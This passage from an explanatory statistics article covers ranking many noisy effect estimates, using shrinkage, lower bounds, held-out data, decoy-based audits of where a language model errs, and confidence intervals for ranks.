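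Harrison and colleagues then compared tumours with normal tissue from 97 breast cancer patients. Of 17,932 genes, 13,784 were significant, too many to help a biologist choose what to study. The top genes by p-value were mostly involved in cell division, while the top genes by confect included some involved in signalling between cells and the growth of blood vessels. Every gene was measured in the same patients, so the p-value ranking was close to a ranking by Cohen's d. It differed from the confect ranking because some genes change by a similar amount in every patient. They accept that such genes might make reliable markers of disease. Their title calls the confect list "more biologically useful", but they didn't test whether it led to better discoveries.

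In a subset of only ten patients, a gene called COMP rose from 45th to 3rd by luck. Ranking by a lower bound reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because luck that inflates an estimate also raises its lower bound. The top genes' confects were also much smaller relative to their estimates than in the full data, which was a useful warning that the order was uncertain.

### Shrunken fold changes

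RNA sequencing made noisy fold changes more common, because it counts molecules and many genes have low counts. A gene with one molecule in healthy tissue and eight in diseased tissue seems to have changed eightfold. Shrinkage reduces such estimates, but with a normal prior it also shrinks real effects that are unusually large. The software package apeglm, released in 2018, instead uses a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than a normal curve.

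Suppose two genes have estimated log fold changes of 1 and 5, both with a standard error of 1. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 halves these estimates, to 0.5 and 2.5. A Cauchy prior with a scale of 1, which puts half of all true effects between −1 and 1, gives most likely values of 0.36 and 4.6. The Cauchy prior shrinks the small estimate more, because it is probably noise, and the large one much less, because it is probably real. This makes sense if most genes barely change and a few change enormously.

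*Adaptive priors for estimating effect size with genomic data*, a set of slides on these methods, uses a yeast experiment to question ranking by p-value. The researchers disabled a gene that regulates many others, and with so many replicates the null hypothesis was probably false for nearly every gene. A p-value then measures how badly the data fit a hypothesis that nobody believes, whereas an analyst can estimate the size of each change from any number of samples.

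### Why the top of a list is overestimated

A component reaches the top of a list partly because its effect is large and partly because chance error raised its estimate. Suppose the courier company tries 100 changes, each measured as precisely as A, and the true savings have a standard deviation of 0.3 hours around zero. On average, the top-ranked change will appear to save 0.90 hours but will really save about 0.63. The individual estimates are unbiased, and the exaggeration comes from choosing the highest.

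Shrinkage corrects for this if the prior is right, since 0.90 times A's multiplier of 0.69 is about 0.63. Another remedy is to widen the intervals. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2005 that if an analyst selects 10 of 1,000 components, each interval needs coverage of 1 − 0.05 × 10/1,000, or 99.95%, to keep the expected share of wrong intervals below 5%. Each interval then extends 3.5 standard errors on each side instead of two.

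The most direct remedy is held-out data, which the analyst sets aside before ranking anything. If the company measures the winning change again on new deliveries, the new estimate will equal the true 0.63 on average, because those deliveries played no part in the choice. But sorting the finalists again by their held-out results and reporting the best one's figure would bring the bias back.

If no new data are available, holding out data makes the choice less accurate. If the company uses half its deliveries to choose and half to measure, the winner will save about 0.55 hours on average instead of 0.63. That loss is usually acceptable if someone will rely on the measured saving. When the only purpose is to pick the best change, using all the data to choose is better.

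### An audit that uses decoys

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) applied both ideas to finding where a language model makes its mistakes. Their procedure, JANUS, starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. For each property, JANUS compares the model's error rates on questions with and without that property.

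JANUS then makes decoys by shuffling a property's labels among the questions, which breaks any link with errors but keeps the group sizes. At each possible cutoff, it estimates the share of false findings as

(number of properties × share of decoys that pass) / number of real properties that pass.

For example, if 5% of decoys pass, about 0.5 properties in a list of ten would be expected to pass by chance. If six real properties pass, the estimated share of them that passed by chance is 0.5/6, or 8%. JANUS uses the lowest cutoff that keeps this share at or below 10%. It then checks each surviving property on held-out questions, where the difference must be in the same direction as before and at least ten percentage points.

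Repantis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables, and on samples from two public benchmarks. On the lookup questions, JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved a long chain of lookups. The model got 65% of long-chain questions wrong and 7.5% of the rest. JANUS confirmed no patterns on either benchmark. A permutation test with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 10% gave identical results, so JANUS's decoys had no advantage over an established method.

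To measure false reports, they shuffled the errors 50,000 times so that no pattern was real. To measure power, they simulated data with one real pattern. The false reports in the table are those that survived the held-out check.

| Data | Properties | Chance of a false report, JANUS | Chance of a false report, Benjamini–Hochberg | Chance that JANUS confirms a 15-point difference | Difference that JANUS confirms about 80% of the time |
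|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 10 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

The high false-report rate on LongBench comes largely from using too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a single property can pass the first stage if its difference is larger than every decoy's. If no property has a real effect, properties and decoys behave alike, so the largest of the 141 differences belongs to a property 41 times in 141, or 29% of the time. JANUS selected at least one property in 23% of the shuffled datasets before the held-out check. In a separate run, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the false-report rate after that check from 8.4% to 3.7%.

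JANUS also sorts properties by the raw difference, with one cutoff for all of them. A property shared by only a few questions has a noisier difference, so it can pass the cutoff by chance more easily, as D did at the courier company. Dividing by the standard error would be reasonable at this stage, since the purpose is to screen out noise.

In an earlier version of the audit's LongBench analysis, 20 of 34 properties had differences of at least ten points, but only one passed the decoy cutoff. Its difference shrank from 36 points on the first half of the data to 5 on the held-out half. Repantis and colleagues rightly say that this doesn't prove the true difference is zero, because with 58 held-out questions the standard error is at least 13 points. The audit also confirmed no differences on the benchmarks, but this is similarly weak evidence that there are no real differences, because it would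 have missed most differences of 15 points.

### How certain is the order?

A component's rank is also uncertain, and confidence intervals for the individual effects don't directly show how uncertain. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) develops confidence intervals for the ranks themselves. The basic method compares every pair of components, correcting for the number of comparisons. If k components are clearly better than a given one and j are clearly worse, the interval for its rank runs from k + 1 to N − j, where N is the total number of components.

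The courier company has six pairs of changes to compare. With a simple correction that divides 0.05 by six, two changes differ clearly only if the gap between them is at least 2.64 standard errors. The largest gaps are 2.3 standard errors, between C and B, and 2.2, between A and B, so every change could have any rank from 1 to 4. The company has good evidence that A, B and C each save time, but not enough to put the four changes in order. With 100 times as many deliveries on every route and the same estimates, it could separate every pair.

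Mogstad and colleagues found that conclusions about which countries do best and worst in reading, maths and science are fairly robust. They also ranked American commuting zones by how well children do compared with their parents. The confidence intervals for the ranks were narrow for the 50 most populous zones, but the ranking became much less informative when they included every zone or used smaller areas such as counties. Smaller areas usually have fewer people, and a longer list has more near-ties. The R package *csranks* (2024) calculates these intervals.

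When the data can't order the top few, the analyst should present them as a group, with an interval for each effect, instead of numbering them. Collecting more data on those few will help settle their order more than collecting it on the whole list. If someone has to choose before then, they can choose on practical grounds between components whose intervals are narrow and close together, because the wrong choice would lose little. When the intervals are wide, as for A and D, the wrong choice could lose a lot, so another round of testing may be worthwhile.

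### When a plain sort is good enough

If all the estimates have the same standard error, shrinking them towards zero multiplies each by the same number, and taking a lower bound subtracts the same amount from each. Either way, positive effects stay in the same order as the original estimates. The standard errors may be nearly equal when an analyst measures 1,000 neurons on the same large set of prompts, if the neurons' effects vary by similar amounts from prompt to prompt.

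A plain sort also works when the standard errors differ but are all small compared with the gaps between effects. A quick check is to sort the list once by estimate and once by lower bound. If the same components rank highest both times, the plain sort is fine. If some drop a long way in the second list, as D does, the analyst should use one of the other methods or collect more data on them. The plain sort gets only the order right, so any effect size quoted for the top component should still come from held-out data or a shrunken estimate.
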